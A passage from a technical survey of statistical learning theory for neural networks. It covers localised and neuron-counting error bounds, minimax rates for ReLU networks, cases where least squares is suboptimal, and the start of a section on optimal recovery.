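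They apply this to flow matching, which trains a generative model by having a network learn a velocity field that moves points of random noise to points that look like the data. In the simplest version, rectified flow, one draws a noise point $X_0$, a data point $X_1$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict $X_1 - X_0$ from $t$ and the mixture $(1-t)X_0 + tX_1$. This is regression with squared loss. For the generated distribution to be within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the squared error of the velocity must be of order $\varepsilon^2$. With a bound of $\sqrt{P/n}$ on that error, the number of samples required is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$, as in earlier analyses. With a bound of $P/n$, it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 100 times fewer samples, apart from constants and the approximation error. Networks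 that solve differential equations also allow a localised analysis.

In experiments with data in 2 to 32 dimensions, the excess error of rectified flow fell roughly like $1/n$, as predicted, although the networks used an activation function that the theorem does not cover. For a variant whose training targets grow without limit at one end of the time interval, the proven sample size is again $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The theorem's statistical term also grows with the number of parameters. A single weight matrix between two of the test networks' 512-neuron layers has 262,144 entries, so the bound gives little information about these networks until $n$ is well above that number.

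## How do approximation rates and parameter counts give the optimal rate?

Most of the proofs so far limit a network class by the size of its weights. An older approach limits the number of neurons $N$ and puts almost no restriction on the weights. The estimation error is then of order $N/n$ up to logarithms, the approximation error falls as $N$ grows, and the best $N$ balances the two. This gives the minimax rate for the variation space and for Hölder functions, but only with an approximation bound sharper than the $1/N$ from the sampling argument.

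### Why the estimation term is divided by $n$

An oracle inequality compares an estimator with the best function in its class, which only an oracle would know in advance. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, use one for least squares over ReLU networks. The noise may be Gaussian, so they clip predictions at a level $B_n$ that grows like $\log n$. With $\hat f_n$ the clipped estimate, the inequality is

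$$\mathbb E\|\hat f_n - h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \le \frac{c\,(\log n)^2\,(\log\mathcal N + 1)}{n} + 2\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\|f-h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} .$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the clipped networks at radius $1/(nB_n)$, where the distance between two functions is their average absolute difference at the sample points, for the worst placement of those points.

A class with only $K$ functions shows where the $1/n$ comes from. Assume that outputs and predictions lie in $[-B,B]$. For each $f$, let $e = \|f-h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)}$ be its excess risk and let $\hat e = L_n(f) - L_n(h)$ be the estimate of $e$ from the data. Each term in the average $\hat e$ has variance at most $16B^2e$, as we saw earlier. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the deviation of an average in terms of its variance, then gives for every $s > 0$

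$$\mathbb P\Big(e - \hat e \ge \tfrac12(e+s)\Big) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{ns}{139B^2}\Big).$$

The deviation on the left includes half of $e$, so the proof compares each function's error with itself rather than with a fixed level.

Adding up the probabilities for all $K$ functions shows that $e \le 2\hat e + s$ holds for the whole class, except with probability at most $K\exp(-ns/139B^2)$. Least squares picks the function with the smallest $\hat e$, and for any fixed $f$ the average of $\hat e$ is $\|f-h\|^2$. Hence

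$$\mathbb E\|\hat f_n-h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \le 2\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\|f-h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} + \frac{139B^2(\log K+1)}{n}.$$

The factor of 2 on the approximation error comes from allowing a deviation of $e/2$. With $K = 1{,}000$ and $B = 1$, the last term is 0.0011 at a million samples, compared with 0.0074 for the usual bound on the largest gap between true and training error. Because of its large constant, the last term is smaller than the usual bound only above about 22,000 samples.

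For an infinite class, a finite cover replaces the $K$ functions. Moving a prediction by $1/n$ changes its loss by order $1/n$, so a cover of radius $1/n$ is fine enough.

### Counting neurons

Yang and Zhou bound the covering number of networks with $N$ neurons using the pseudo-dimension. The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest number of points that can each be given a threshold so that functions in the class lie above or below the thresholds in every combination. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, it is at most of order $N\log N$.

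This bound does not depend on the size of the weights, roughly because each neuron is on at some sample points and off at the others, and a hyperplane can separate $n$ points in at most about $n^d$ ways. So $N$ neurons have at most about $n^{dN}$ on-off patterns, however large the weights are, and the logarithm of that number is $dN\log n$.

The logarithm of the covering number is at most of order $N\log N \cdot \log(nB_n^2)$. Together with the $(\log n)^2$ in the oracle inequality, this makes the estimation error of order

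$$\frac{N(\log n)^4}{n}.$$

### Sampling alone gives only $n^{-1/2}$

Drawing $N$ neurons at random, as in the Rademacher proof, approximates a target in the variation space with a squared error of order $1/N$. Yang and Zhou trace this argument to Maurey. Barron used it in the early 1990s to show that networks with sigmoid neurons (whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1) approximate certain functions at a rate whose exponent does not depend on the dimension.

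If we ignore logarithms, the sum $N/n + 1/N$ is smallest at $N = \sqrt n$, where both terms equal $n^{-1/2}$. Kohler and Langer credit Barron with this rate, up to a logarithm, for functions whose Fourier transform has a finite first moment. This matches the rate from the global Rademacher bound, so the improved estimation term does not improve the rate on its own.

### How the shape of the neuron helps

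Maurey's argument uses only the size of a neuron's output. The ReLU is also linear on each side of its kink, which we can use to reduce the sampling variance. For simplicity, we assume the inputs are uniform on the unit ball.

Divide the sphere of unit vectors $v$ into about $N$ cells. The sphere has dimension $d$, so each cell has a diameter of about $N^{-1/d}$. Place a fixed neuron at every corner $w_k$ of every cell. Any $v$ in a cell is a positive combination $v = \sum_k c_k w_k$ of that cell's corners, and we replace its neuron with the same combination of corner neurons:

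$$\sigma(v\cdot\tilde x) \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_k c_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot\tilde x), \qquad \tilde x = (x,1).$$

The replacement is exact at $x$ if all the neurons in the cell are on, or all are off, because $\sigma$ is then linear over the cell. An error occurs only at inputs where some neurons are on and others off. These inputs make up a fraction of about $N^{-1/d}$ of the ball, and every neuron in the cell outputs at most order $N^{-1/d}$ there, so the error is also at most of that order.

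The target is now a sum over the corner neurons plus an integral of small errors, and we only need to sample the integral. One random draw has a variance of about $N^{-1/d}\cdot N^{-2/d}$, averaged over inputs. With $N$ draws the squared error is

$$\frac1N\cdot N^{-1/d}\cdot N^{-2/d} = N^{-\frac{d+3}{d}} .$$

The total weight grows by at most a constant factor. The rate for neurons that jump from 0 to 1 is slower, without the factor $N^{-2/d}$, because their error near the jump is not small.

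According to Yang and Zhou, Bach first obtained the ReLU rate from a problem in geometry, approximating convex bodies by finite sums of line segments. Siegel and Xu extended the rate to powers of the ReLU and showed that it is sharp, and Siegel proved that it also holds for the maximum error over all inputs. With 100 neurons, ignoring constants, the squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.00063 in five dimensions, but only to 0.0087 in a hundred dimensions.

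### The optimal rate for the variation space

With the sharper approximation bound, the two errors are equal when

$$\frac Nn = N^{-\frac{d+3}{d}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = n^{\frac{d}{2d+3}}, \qquad \frac Nn = n^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}} .$$

This is the minimax rate. Yang and Zhou prove it with an extra factor of $(\log n)^4$ for least squares over networks with $N$ neurons and any weight limit $M \ge 1$.

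Both improvements are necessary. The table shows the smallest achievable sum of the two errors for each combination, ignoring constants and logarithms. The estimation term $\sqrt{N/n}$ comes from taking a supremum over the whole class.

| Estimation error | Squared approximation error | Rate | $d=5$, a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{N/n}$ | $1/N$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.010 |
| $\sqrt{N/n}$ | $N^{-(d+3)/d}$ | $n^{-(d+3)/(3d+6)}$ | 0.0052 |
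| $N/n$ | $1/N$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0010 |
| $N/n$ | $N^{-(d+3)/d}$ | $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ | 0.00020 |

In the last row the best network has about 203 neurons. Each has six inner weights and one outer weight, so the network has about 1,400 parameters. Including the factor $(\log n)^4$ raises the theorem's bound at this sample size from 0.00020 to about 7.

A covering argument shows that no better approximation bound is possible, apart from logarithms. Suppose that some network in $\mathcal F$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of every target in $\mathcal H$. A cover of $\mathcal F$ by balls of radius $\varepsilon$ then becomes a cover of $\mathcal H$ if we double the radius. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, state this as

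$$\mathcal N(\varepsilon, \mathcal F) \ge \mathcal N(4\varepsilon, \mathcal H),$$

where the other factor of 2 allows for centres that lie outside $\mathcal H$. The right-hand side has a logarithm of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$ for the variation space, and the left-hand side has one of order $N$ up to logarithms. The squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is therefore at least of order $N^{-(d+3)/d}$.

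### Hölder targets

Rough functions lie outside the variation space, so the approximation takes two steps. By Yang and Zhou's theorem, some function $g$ with variation norm $K$ comes within $K^{-2\alpha/(d+3-2\alpha)}$ of the target (here unsquared) when $\alpha < (d+3)/2$. A network with $N$ neurons then comes within $K N^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$ of $g$. The two errors are equal at

$$K = N^{\frac{d+3-2\alpha}{2d}},$$

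where each is $N^{-\alpha/d}$. The squared approximation error is therefore $N^{-2\alpha/d}$, and balancing it against $N/n$ gives

$$N = n^{\frac{d}{d+2\alpha}}, \qquad \frac Nn = n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{d+2\alpha}},$$

again the minimax rate, up to the same $(\log n)^4$.

For functions of five variables with two bounded derivatives and a million samples, the best network has about 2,150 neurons and a squared error of 0.0022, ignoring constants and logarithms. If Maurey's $K^2/N$ replaces the sharper bound in the second step, the best network has 10,000 neurons and the error is 0.01. In general, Maurey's bound gives the rate $n^{-2\alpha/(d+3+2\alpha)}$, which is the same as the global Rademacher rate for this class and has $d+3$ where the optimal rate has $d$.

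Deep ReLU networks were already known to reach the minimax rate for Hölder functions, but it was unknown whether networks with one hidden layer could. Yang and Zhou cite McCaffrey and Gallant's earlier rate of about $n^{-2\alpha/(d+5+2\alpha)}$ for a special cosine-shaped neuron. In the five-variable example, that rate gives 0.019.

The theorem requires a weight limit $M$ of at least $N^{(d+3-2\alpha)/(2d)}$, about 22 in the example, but $M$ can be arbitrarily large. In the Rademacher proof, by contrast, a larger $M$ always raises the estimation error.

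The difference is greatest for functions with jumps. Suppose that the inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and that the target jumps from 0 to 1 at an unknown point $t$. Two neurons can form a ramp of width $\delta$,

$$\frac{\sigma(x-t) - \sigma(x-t-\delta)}{\delta},$$

with a squared error of order $\delta$ and a total weight of order $1/\delta$. The global Rademacher bound is then of order $\delta + 1/(\delta\sqrt n)$. Its smallest value is of order $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.03 at a million samples. If we count neurons, there are always two, so we can choose $\delta = 1/n$ and get an error of order $1/n$ up to logarithms.

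Hayakawa and Suzuki prove in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* that, for piecewise constant functions, least squares over sparse deep networks, in which most weights are zero, reaches a rate of $n^{-1}$ up to logarithmic factors, while no linear method can do better than $n^{-1/2}$. Linear methods do worse because their worst-case error over a class is the same as over all weighted averages of its functions. The averages of step functions include every function that increases from 0 to 1, and such increasing functions are much harder to learn than a single step.

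### Deep networks and composed functions

The minimax rate for a Hölder class is slow when $d$ is large, for any method. Deep networks can do better when the target has a known kind of structure. Kohler and Langer study targets built by composing functions of a few variables each, such as

$$h(x) = g\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\; f_2(x_3,x_4,x_5),\; f_3(x_6,x_7)\big).$$

They motivate this with technical systems that engineers assemble from modules. If each component has $K$ inputs and smoothness $p \ge 1$, and its slope is bounded, the excess risk of least squares is at most of order

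$$(\log n)^6 \max_{(p,K)} n^{-\frac{2p}{2p+K}},$$

where the maximum is over the components. The total number of inputs $d$ does not affect the exponent.

In the example, suppose every component has a bounded slope and no further smoothness. No component has more than three inputs, so the rate is $n^{-2/5}$, compared with $n^{-2/9}$ for a general function of seven variables. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes $10^5$ samples at the first rate and $10^9$ at the second. Because the slopes are bounded, the later components multiply an error in an inner function by at most a constant. The learner does not need to know which inputs belong together, since the class contains all networks of a given width and depth.

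Schmidt-Hieber proved a similar result in 2020 for sparse networks. That theorem fixes how many weights are nonzero but not which ones, and this makes the estimator hard to implement. Kohler and Langer showed that sparsity is unnecessary. Their networks are fully connected, and they can be either wide or deep:

- The depth is of order $\log n$ and the width of order $n^{K/(4p+2K)}$.
- The width is constant and the depth is of order $n^{K/(4p+2K)}\log n$.

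For $p = 1$, $K = 3$ and a million samples, $n^{K/(4p+2K)}$ is about 63.

### Why depth does not beat the minimax rate

Deep networks can reach the same approximation error as shallow ones with fewer parameters. Kohler and Langer showed that fully connected networks of constant width with $W$ weights can approximate Hölder functions with an unsquared error of order $W^{-2\alpha/d}$, while the best order for one hidden layer is $W^{-\alpha/d}$, up to logarithms. If the estimation error were still $W/n$, deep networks would converge faster than the minimax rate, which is impossible.

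The estimation error is in fact larger. Barron and Klusowski quote bounds of order $W$ times the depth, up to logarithms, on the VC dimension, a close relative of the pseudo-dimension. At constant width the depth is proportional to $W$, so the estimation error is of order $W^2/n$. The sum $W^2/n + W^{-4\alpha/d}$ is the shallow-network sum with $W^2$ in place of $N$, and its minimum is again of order $n^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$.

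Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, explain this by counting bits instead of parameters. The metric entropy of a class is the number of bits that it takes to describe its functions to a given accuracy, so no method can use fewer. They give an extreme example with three parameters,

$$\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3 x\rfloor)\big),$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. Functions of this form can approximate any continuous function on $[0,1]$ as closely as we like. The parameters must carry all the information about the function, so they need more and more digits as the accuracy improves. For regression this family is useless without further limits, because it can fit any data.

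Ou and Bölcskei measured the number of bits for fully connected ReLU networks. If the width is $W$, the depth is $L$ and every weight is at most 1 in absolute value, the metric entropy at radius $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$W^2L\,\Big(L\log(W+1) + \log\frac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

The factor $W^2L$ is the number of weights, up to a constant, and the bracket is the number of bits per weight, which grows with the depth. They proved upper and lower bounds of this form, with the lower bound holding for widths and depths of at least 60. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 2.8 billion, which they did not try to reduce.

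A deep network can also have more capacity than a shallow one without a better approximation bound. Yang and Zhou analyse convolutional networks, whose layers each apply a short filter to the previous layer's output. With $L$ layers, such a network has about $L$ parameters and an estimation error of order $L^2/n$, but their bound on its approximation error is only that of a shallow network with $L$ neurons. For the variation space, balancing $L^2/n$ against $L^{-(d+3)/d}$ gives a rate of $n^{-(d+3)/(3d+3)}$. In five dimensions with a million samples, this rate is 0.0022, more than ten times the minimax value.

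### Removing the logarithms

The factor $(\log n)^6$ in Kohler and Langer's theorem is about 7 million when $n$ is a million. For functions on $[0,1]$ with slope at most 1, Ou and Bölcskei removed this factor, proving a bound of order $n^{-2/3}$ for least squares over ReLU networks. They state that the same holds for functions of several variables, but don't give the details. Nagler's bound, mentioned in the first section, has no extra logarithms for Hölder functions.

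Their networks have constant width and a depth $L$ of order $n^{1/6}$, about 10 at a million samples before constants. The argument has three parts:

- The unsquared approximation error is of order $L^{-2}$, so the squared error is of order $L^{-4} = n^{-2/3}$. Earlier constructions with this accuracy needed arbitrarily large weights, and no finite cover exists for a class with unlimited weights. In the new construction no weight exceeds 1.
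- The metric entropy is of order $L\,(L + \log n)$. The logarithm comes from the fine radius of the cover, but $L$ grows faster than $\log n$, so the entropy is of order $L^2 = n^{1/3}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $n^{-2/3}$ again.
- The target lies in $[-1,1]$, so they clip the predictions at 1 and not at a level that grows with $n$. Their oracle inequality then has no factor of $(\log n)^2$.

They use this to derive a general sufficient condition for least squares to be optimal. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the unsquared accuracy that corresponds to the minimax rate. Least squares is optimal if the network class approximates every target to within order $\varepsilon_n$, and its metric entropy at radius $\varepsilon_n^2$ is at most a constant multiple of the target class's entropy at radius $\varepsilon_n$. By the covering argument above, a class that approximates every target can hardly have much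 less entropy than the target class, so the condition requires the network class to be nearly as small as possible.

### Small networks and unknown smoothness

The optimal $N$ in these theorems is smaller than $n$, so for large $n$ the network has fewer parameters than there are samples. Yang and Zhou point out that modern networks usually have many more parameters than samples, and that the analysis therefore can't explain their performance.

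The constructed networks can also be enormous. For a function of three variables with slope at most 1 and a million samples, Kohler and Langer's approximation theorem requires 294,912 neurons per layer, or about 87 billion weights between two neighbouring layers. They did not try to minimise the constants, so this width is probably far larger than necessary, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a smaller network.

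Covering numbers can sometimes handle wide networks. Barron and Klusowski extended the sampling argument to deep networks by making all weights non-negative and treating them as probabilities. A random draw then gives a sparse network close to the original, so they can count the possible sparse networks instead of the original parameters. The width enters their bound only through a logarithm, but the exponent is 1/2, the same as for plain sampling with one hidden layer. The localised proof in the previous section also approximates a wide network by a narrow one, but it reaches the optimal exponent because it uses the sharper approximation bound.

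The best $N$ also depends on the smoothness of the target, which the learner does not know. With five inputs and a million samples, the best width is about 203 neurons for a target in the variation space and about 19,300 for a general function with slope at most 1. Using the larger network on the smoother target raises the estimation error from 0.0002 to 0.019, while using the smaller network on the rougher target raises the squared approximation error from 0.019 to 0.12.

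Kohler and Langer suggest fitting networks of several sizes to one half of the data and keeping the one with the smallest error on the other half. Trying every power of two up to a million means comparing about 20 widths, one of which is within a factor of 2 of the best. By the inequality for finite classes, choosing among them adds an error of order $(\log 20)/(n/2)$, or 0.000006 at a million samples, ignoring constants. Halving the training data has a larger effect, multiplying the variation-space bound in five dimensions by about 1.5, but the rate in $n$ stays the same.

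## When is least squares itself suboptimal?

When a proven error bound for least squares is larger than the minimax rate, either the proof is loose or the estimator is suboptimal. In the cases so far the proof was loose, and localisation or counting neurons fixed it. When least squares is run over a class with entropy exponent $p > 2$, the estimator itself can be suboptimal.

### Why shrinking the ball stops helping

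In chaining, a cover at scale $\varepsilon$ contributes about $\varepsilon^{1-p/2}/\sqrt n$ to the complexity. When $p > 2$, this grows as the covers get finer, so we have to stop at some scale $\gamma$. Functions within $\gamma$ of each other agree with the signs equally well up to $\gamma$, so stopping there costs at most $\gamma$. Balancing this cost against the finest cover gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\gamma^{1-p/2}}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma = n^{-1/p} .$$

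The radius of the ball does not appear, so the localised bound is $n^{-1/p}$ too. The minimax rate is $n^{-2/(2+p)}$, which is faster.

For functions of three variables with slope at most 1, $p = 3$ and the two rates are $n^{-1/3}$ and $n^{-2/5}$. At a million samples they are 0.01 and 0.004, ignoring constants. Reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes $10^6$ samples at the slower rate and $10^5$ at the faster one. The ratio of the rates is $n^{(p-2)/(p(p+2))}$, which at a million samples is at most 3.3 for any $p$.

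The complexity of this class really is that large. If a million sample points lie on a grid with spacing 0.01 in the unit cube, a tent-shaped spike of height 0.005 and slope 1 fits around each point without overlapping its neighbours. Pointing each spike up or down gives a function with slope at most 1 that matches any chosen pattern of signs with agreement 0.005, so the complexity is at least 0.005. All these functions lie within 0.005 of the zero function, so even a ball of that radius around zero has this complexity.

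### How least squares can lose the target

A large complexity does not by itself make the excess risk of least squares large, but the spikes can if no function in the class both contains them and stays close to the target.

Let the noise be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Let $h$ be a zigzag with slopes ±1 that runs between about −0.12 and 0.12, so that its mean square is 0.005. The class $\mathcal F$ contains every mixture $(1-u)\,h + u\,s$, where $0 \le u \le 1$ and $s$ is any spike function with heights between −0.005 and 0.005. All these functions have slope at most 1, and the class is convex. Suppose that the target is $h$ itself. The spikes that fit best copy the noise, $s(X_i) = 0.005\,\eta_i$, and then, up to small terms,

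$$L_n(f) - L_n(h) = u^2\|s-h\|_n^2 - \frac{2u}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \eta_i\,(s-h)(X_i) \approx 0.005\,u^2 - 0.01\,u .$$

The minimum is at $u = 1$, so the least squares fit consists only of spikes and has a squared error of about 0.005 at the sample points. A better estimator fits only a multiple of $h$ to the data. Its expected squared error is at most about 0.000026 for every target in the class.

Birgé and Massart (1993), in *Rates of convergence for minimum contrast estimators*, were the first to show that least squares can be suboptimal. They studied Hölder classes on $[0,1]$, for which $p = 1/\alpha$. When $\alpha < 1/2$, their theorem guarantees only a squared error of $n^{-\alpha}$, compared with the optimal $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 1/4$ and a million samples, these are 0.032 and 0.01. To find out whether the gap came only from their proof, they constructed a slightly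 modified Hölder class on which least squares does converge at the slow rate, up to logarithmic factors.

Their regression class is not convex, and the zigzag class is only a small part of the functions with slope at most 1, so neither example proves that least squares is suboptimal over all such functions.

### Convex functions

Least squares can also miss the minimax rate in classes that were not constructed as counterexamples. Kur, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Regression in Multidimensions*, studied least squares over all convex functions on a polytope, a region with flat sides. This estimator has no tuning parameters and can be computed efficiently. Here $p = d/2$, so the minimax rate is $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Up to logarithms, least squares attains it when $d \le 4$, but for $d \ge 5$ its worst-case risk is of order $n^{-2/d}$, which equals $n^{-1/p}$. In eight dimensions with a million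 samples, $n^{-2/d}$ is 0.032 and the minimax rate is 0.01.

The lower bound uses a target made of about $\sqrt n$ flat pieces. The same slow rate holds for convex functions with bounded slope on any convex domain, and for bounded convex functions on a polytope. But least squares over bounded convex functions is optimal on a domain with a smooth boundary, such as a ball, as *Optimality of Maximum Likelihood for Log-Concave Density Estimation and Bounded Convex Regression* (2019) proved.

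Least squares does not reach the $1/n$ rate in high dimension for simple targets either. For a convex target with $k$ flat pieces and $d \ge 5$, Kur, Gao and colleagues give a bound of $(k/n)^{4/d}$ up to logarithms. With one piece, $d = 8$ and a million samples, the bound is 0.001, ignoring logarithms.

Kur and Rakhlin (2021), in *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that such a floor is general. Their fixed-design theorem treats the sample points as given and measures the error there. Let $W$ be the complexity of the class with standard Gaussian noise in place of the random signs. If the class is convex and its functions take values in $[-1,1]$, then up to a correction of order $1/n$

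$$\frac{W^2}{64} \;\le\; \text{error of least squares} \;\le\; 2W$$

for every target in the class. In the zigzag example $W$ is about 0.004, and both ends occur, up to constants. The error is 0.005 when the target is the zigzag. When the target is zero, least squares returns the same spikes, but their error is then only $0.005^2 = 0.000025$.

For $p > 2$, $W$ lies between $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ and $n^{-1/p}$. Some classes attain the lower bound and others attain the upper. The error at the sample points is therefore at least of order $n^{-4/(2+p)}$ for every target, even a simple one.

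When the sample points are random and error is measured on new inputs, the lower bound on the error can be smaller. Kur and Rakhlin showed that the error can fall far below $W^2$ only if a small ball around the target is nearly as complex as the whole class. A class that contains very narrow spikes can meet this condition, because a function can fit the noise at every sample point while hardly changing anywhere else.

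### The excess is bias

The squared error of an estimator is the sum of its variance and its squared bias. The variance measures how much the estimate fluctuates around its average over data sets, and the bias is the distance from that average to the target. *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin, 2023) proves that for convex classes, fixed sample points and Gaussian noise, the variance of least squares is at most a constant times the minimax rate. So if least squares converges more slowly than the minimax rate in this setting, the cause is its bias.

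A short argument shows why. Let $\varepsilon_*^2$ be the minimax rate, and cover the class with balls of radius $\varepsilon_*$. The logarithm of their number is about $n\varepsilon_*^2$, so least squares lands in at least one of them with probability at least $e^{-n\varepsilon_*^2}$. Let $c$ be the centre of that ball. Least squares projects the data onto a convex set, and a projection never increases distances, so a small change in the noise changes the fit by no more than that amount. Gaussian concentration then implies

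$$\mathbb P\big(\|\hat f_n - c\|_n \le \text{average} - t\big) \le e^{-nt^2/2} .$$

The fit lies within $\varepsilon_*$ of $c$ with probability at least $e^{-n\varepsilon_*^2}$, so $\varepsilon_*$ can be at most $t = \sqrt2\,\varepsilon_*$ below the average distance to $c$. The average distance is therefore at most $(1+\sqrt2)\,\varepsilon_*$. Since $c$ does not depend on the noise, the variance is at most of order $\varepsilon_*^2$.

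In the zigzag example, the spikes average to zero over the noise, so the average fit is zero. The squared bias is 0.005 and the variance is 0.000025. Averaging the fits from many independent data sets would remove the variance but not the bias. For random sample points, the variance result needs extra conditions, such as bounded functions and noise together with a form of norm equivalence at the sample points.

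Even when least squares is suboptimal, no other estimator can beat it by more than a constant factor on every target, provided the sample points are fixed and the class is convex. Chatterjee proved this in 2014. The proof by Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin gives a constant of around 1,000, down from 165,000 in an earlier proof.

### Classes built from sets

Plain least squares is optimal for some classes with $p > 2$. Han (2021) found in *Set Structured Global Empirical Risk Minimizers Are Rate Optimal in General Dimensions* that least squares is optimal for several of them because their complexity comes from a collection of sets.

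The indicator of a set is 1 inside it and 0 outside. If two indicators are at distance $\gamma$, they differ on a share $\gamma^2$ of the inputs, so exchanging them changes the agreement with the signs by only about $\gamma^2$. For spikes the change can be as large as $\gamma$. Stopping the chaining at scale $\gamma$ therefore costs $\gamma^2$, and the balance becomes

$$\gamma^2 = \frac{\gamma^{1-p/2}}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma^2 = n^{-2/(2+p)},$$

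the minimax rate. The full proof covers the class by pairs of sets, one inside and one outside each set in the class, so that the share of sample points between them can be controlled.

Least squares can converge faster than the entropy bound guarantees, as it does in isotonic regression, which fits functions that increase in every coordinate. An increasing function $f$ with values in $[0,1]$ is an average of the indicators of the sets where $f > t$, for $t$ between 0 and 1, so no such function matches random signs better than the best single set of this kind. With three variables, $p = 4$, and least squares attains $n^{-1/3}$ up to logarithms, while the entropy bound guarantees only $n^{-1/4}$. Han proved similar results for finding the edges in an image, for binary classification and for some problems of density estimation. No general condition is known that separates the classes where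 least squares is optimal from those where it is not.

### Linear prediction

Least squares can be suboptimal even in very small classes. In *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors*, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2020) considered linear predictors $w \cdot x$ with $\|w\| \le \sqrt d$, inputs in the unit ball and outputs in $[-1,1]$. They constructed a distribution for which the excess risk of least squares over the best such predictor is at least of order $d^{3/2}/n$. A method whose predictions are not linear in $x$ achieves excess risk of order $d/n$ for every distribution of the inputs.

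In their construction, most inputs have many non-zero coordinates and a small fraction have very few. These rare inputs strongly influence the fit, and least squares overfits them. With 100 dimensions and a million samples, ignoring constants, least squares has risk at least 0.001, while the non-linear method has risk 0.0001. The usual localised bound is $d^2/n$, or 0.01, and they attribute its looseness to the contraction step. Both methods have a $1/n$ rate in $n$, so least squares is worse only in its dependence on $d$.

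### When the target lies outside the class

A model is well specified if the target lies in the class and misspecified otherwise. In the misspecified case, the usual goal is to do nearly as well as the best function in the class. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, compared the best rates for the two problems. For $p < 2$, both are $n^{-2/(2+p)}$. For $p > 2$, the well-specified rate is still $n^{-2/(2+p)}$, but their upper bound for the misspecified problem is the slower $n^{-1/p}$.

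The misspecified problem is harder because a small estimation error adds more excess risk. Suppose the best function in the class is at distance 0.5 from the target, and an estimate lies 0.01 further away in the same direction. Its excess risk is $0.51^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.0101$. If the best function were the target itself, an estimate 0.01 away would have an excess risk of only $0.01^2 = 0.0001$.

Under misspecification, no estimator restricted to the class can improve on $n^{-1/p}$ in general, so the entropy bound for least squares has the right order. For estimators that may leave the class, the proven lower bound is $n^{-1/(p-1)}$, which is slower than the well-specified rate only when $p > 4$. With $p = 10$ and a million samples, the well-specified rate is 0.1, while the best achievable misspecified error lies between 0.22 and 0.25, ignoring constants. For $p = 3$, it was left open whether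 estimators that may leave the class can converge faster than $n^{-1/3}$.

Between the two cases, the rate depends on the squared distance $\Delta^2$ from the target to the class. For $p > 2$, Rakhlin and colleagues bound the excess over the best function in the class, up to constants, by

$$\min\big(n^{-2/(2+p)} + \Delta^2,\; n^{-1/p}\big) .$$

Their estimator attains this without needing the value of $\Delta$. It splits the data into three parts, using the first to divide the class into cells of radius about $n^{-1/(2+p)}$, the second to compute a least squares fit within each cell, and the third to choose how to combine the fits. In the zigzag example, small cells would separate the functions near the target from the spikes, so the spikes could no longer pull the fit away from the target.

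Plain least squares has no such guarantee. Birgé and Massart constructed examples in which a model error smaller than the minimax error can make it perform very poorly. However, Ding, Li and Xue (2025) proved a general upper bound for least squares with $p > 2$ in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*. Up to logarithms, the squared error is at most of order $n^{-1/p} + \Delta^2$, plus a further term when the noise has heavy tails.

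### Which set of networks to search

The variation space always has $p$ below 2, so least squares over ReLU networks with a fixed bound on their total weight avoids this suboptimality.

For rougher targets, the proofs by localisation and by counting neurons avoid this suboptimality by applying least squares to a smaller set of networks instead of the whole target class. With three variables, slope at most 1 and a million samples, the network has about 4,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. That gives it about 20,000 parameters, far too few to put an independent spike at each of a million points. The target lies just outside this smaller set, but the approximation error is no larger than the minimax error, so the rate does not change.

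ReLU networks of unlimited size with slope at most 1 can approximate every function with slope at most 1, including all the spike functions. Limiting only the slope therefore leaves $p = 3$, and the entropy bound for least squares is again 0.01.

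## Can the error be bounded without a complexity term?

The proofs so far bound how far sample averages can stray from their expectations, which leaves a term such as $M/\sqrt n$ or $N/n$ in the result. Sometimes that term has little to do with how hard the problem is. If the outputs are exact, $Y_i = h(X_i)$, one sample is enough to learn a constant function with no error, but the global Rademacher bound $8B\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)$ for the constants in $[-1,1]$ is still 0.064 with 10,000 samples.

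Approximation theory starts instead from the question of whether the samples determine the function. When the data are exact, this approach can remove the complexity term for some classes of networks, but not all. Exact data are common in scientific computing, where each sample is the output of a simulation. From here on, errors are unsquared $L^2$ distances $\|f - h\|$ unless stated otherwise.

### Any function that fits both the data and the model

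Suppose the target $h$ belongs to a class $\mathcal H$ and the data are exact. Then we know only that $h$ lies in the set $\mathcal H_Y$ of functions in $\mathcal H$ that take the observed values. A method has to return a single function for these data, so its best choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains $\mathcal H_Y$. The radius $R$ of this ball, called the Chebyshev radius, is the smallest error that any method can guarantee. Optimal recovery is the search for methods that come close to this error.

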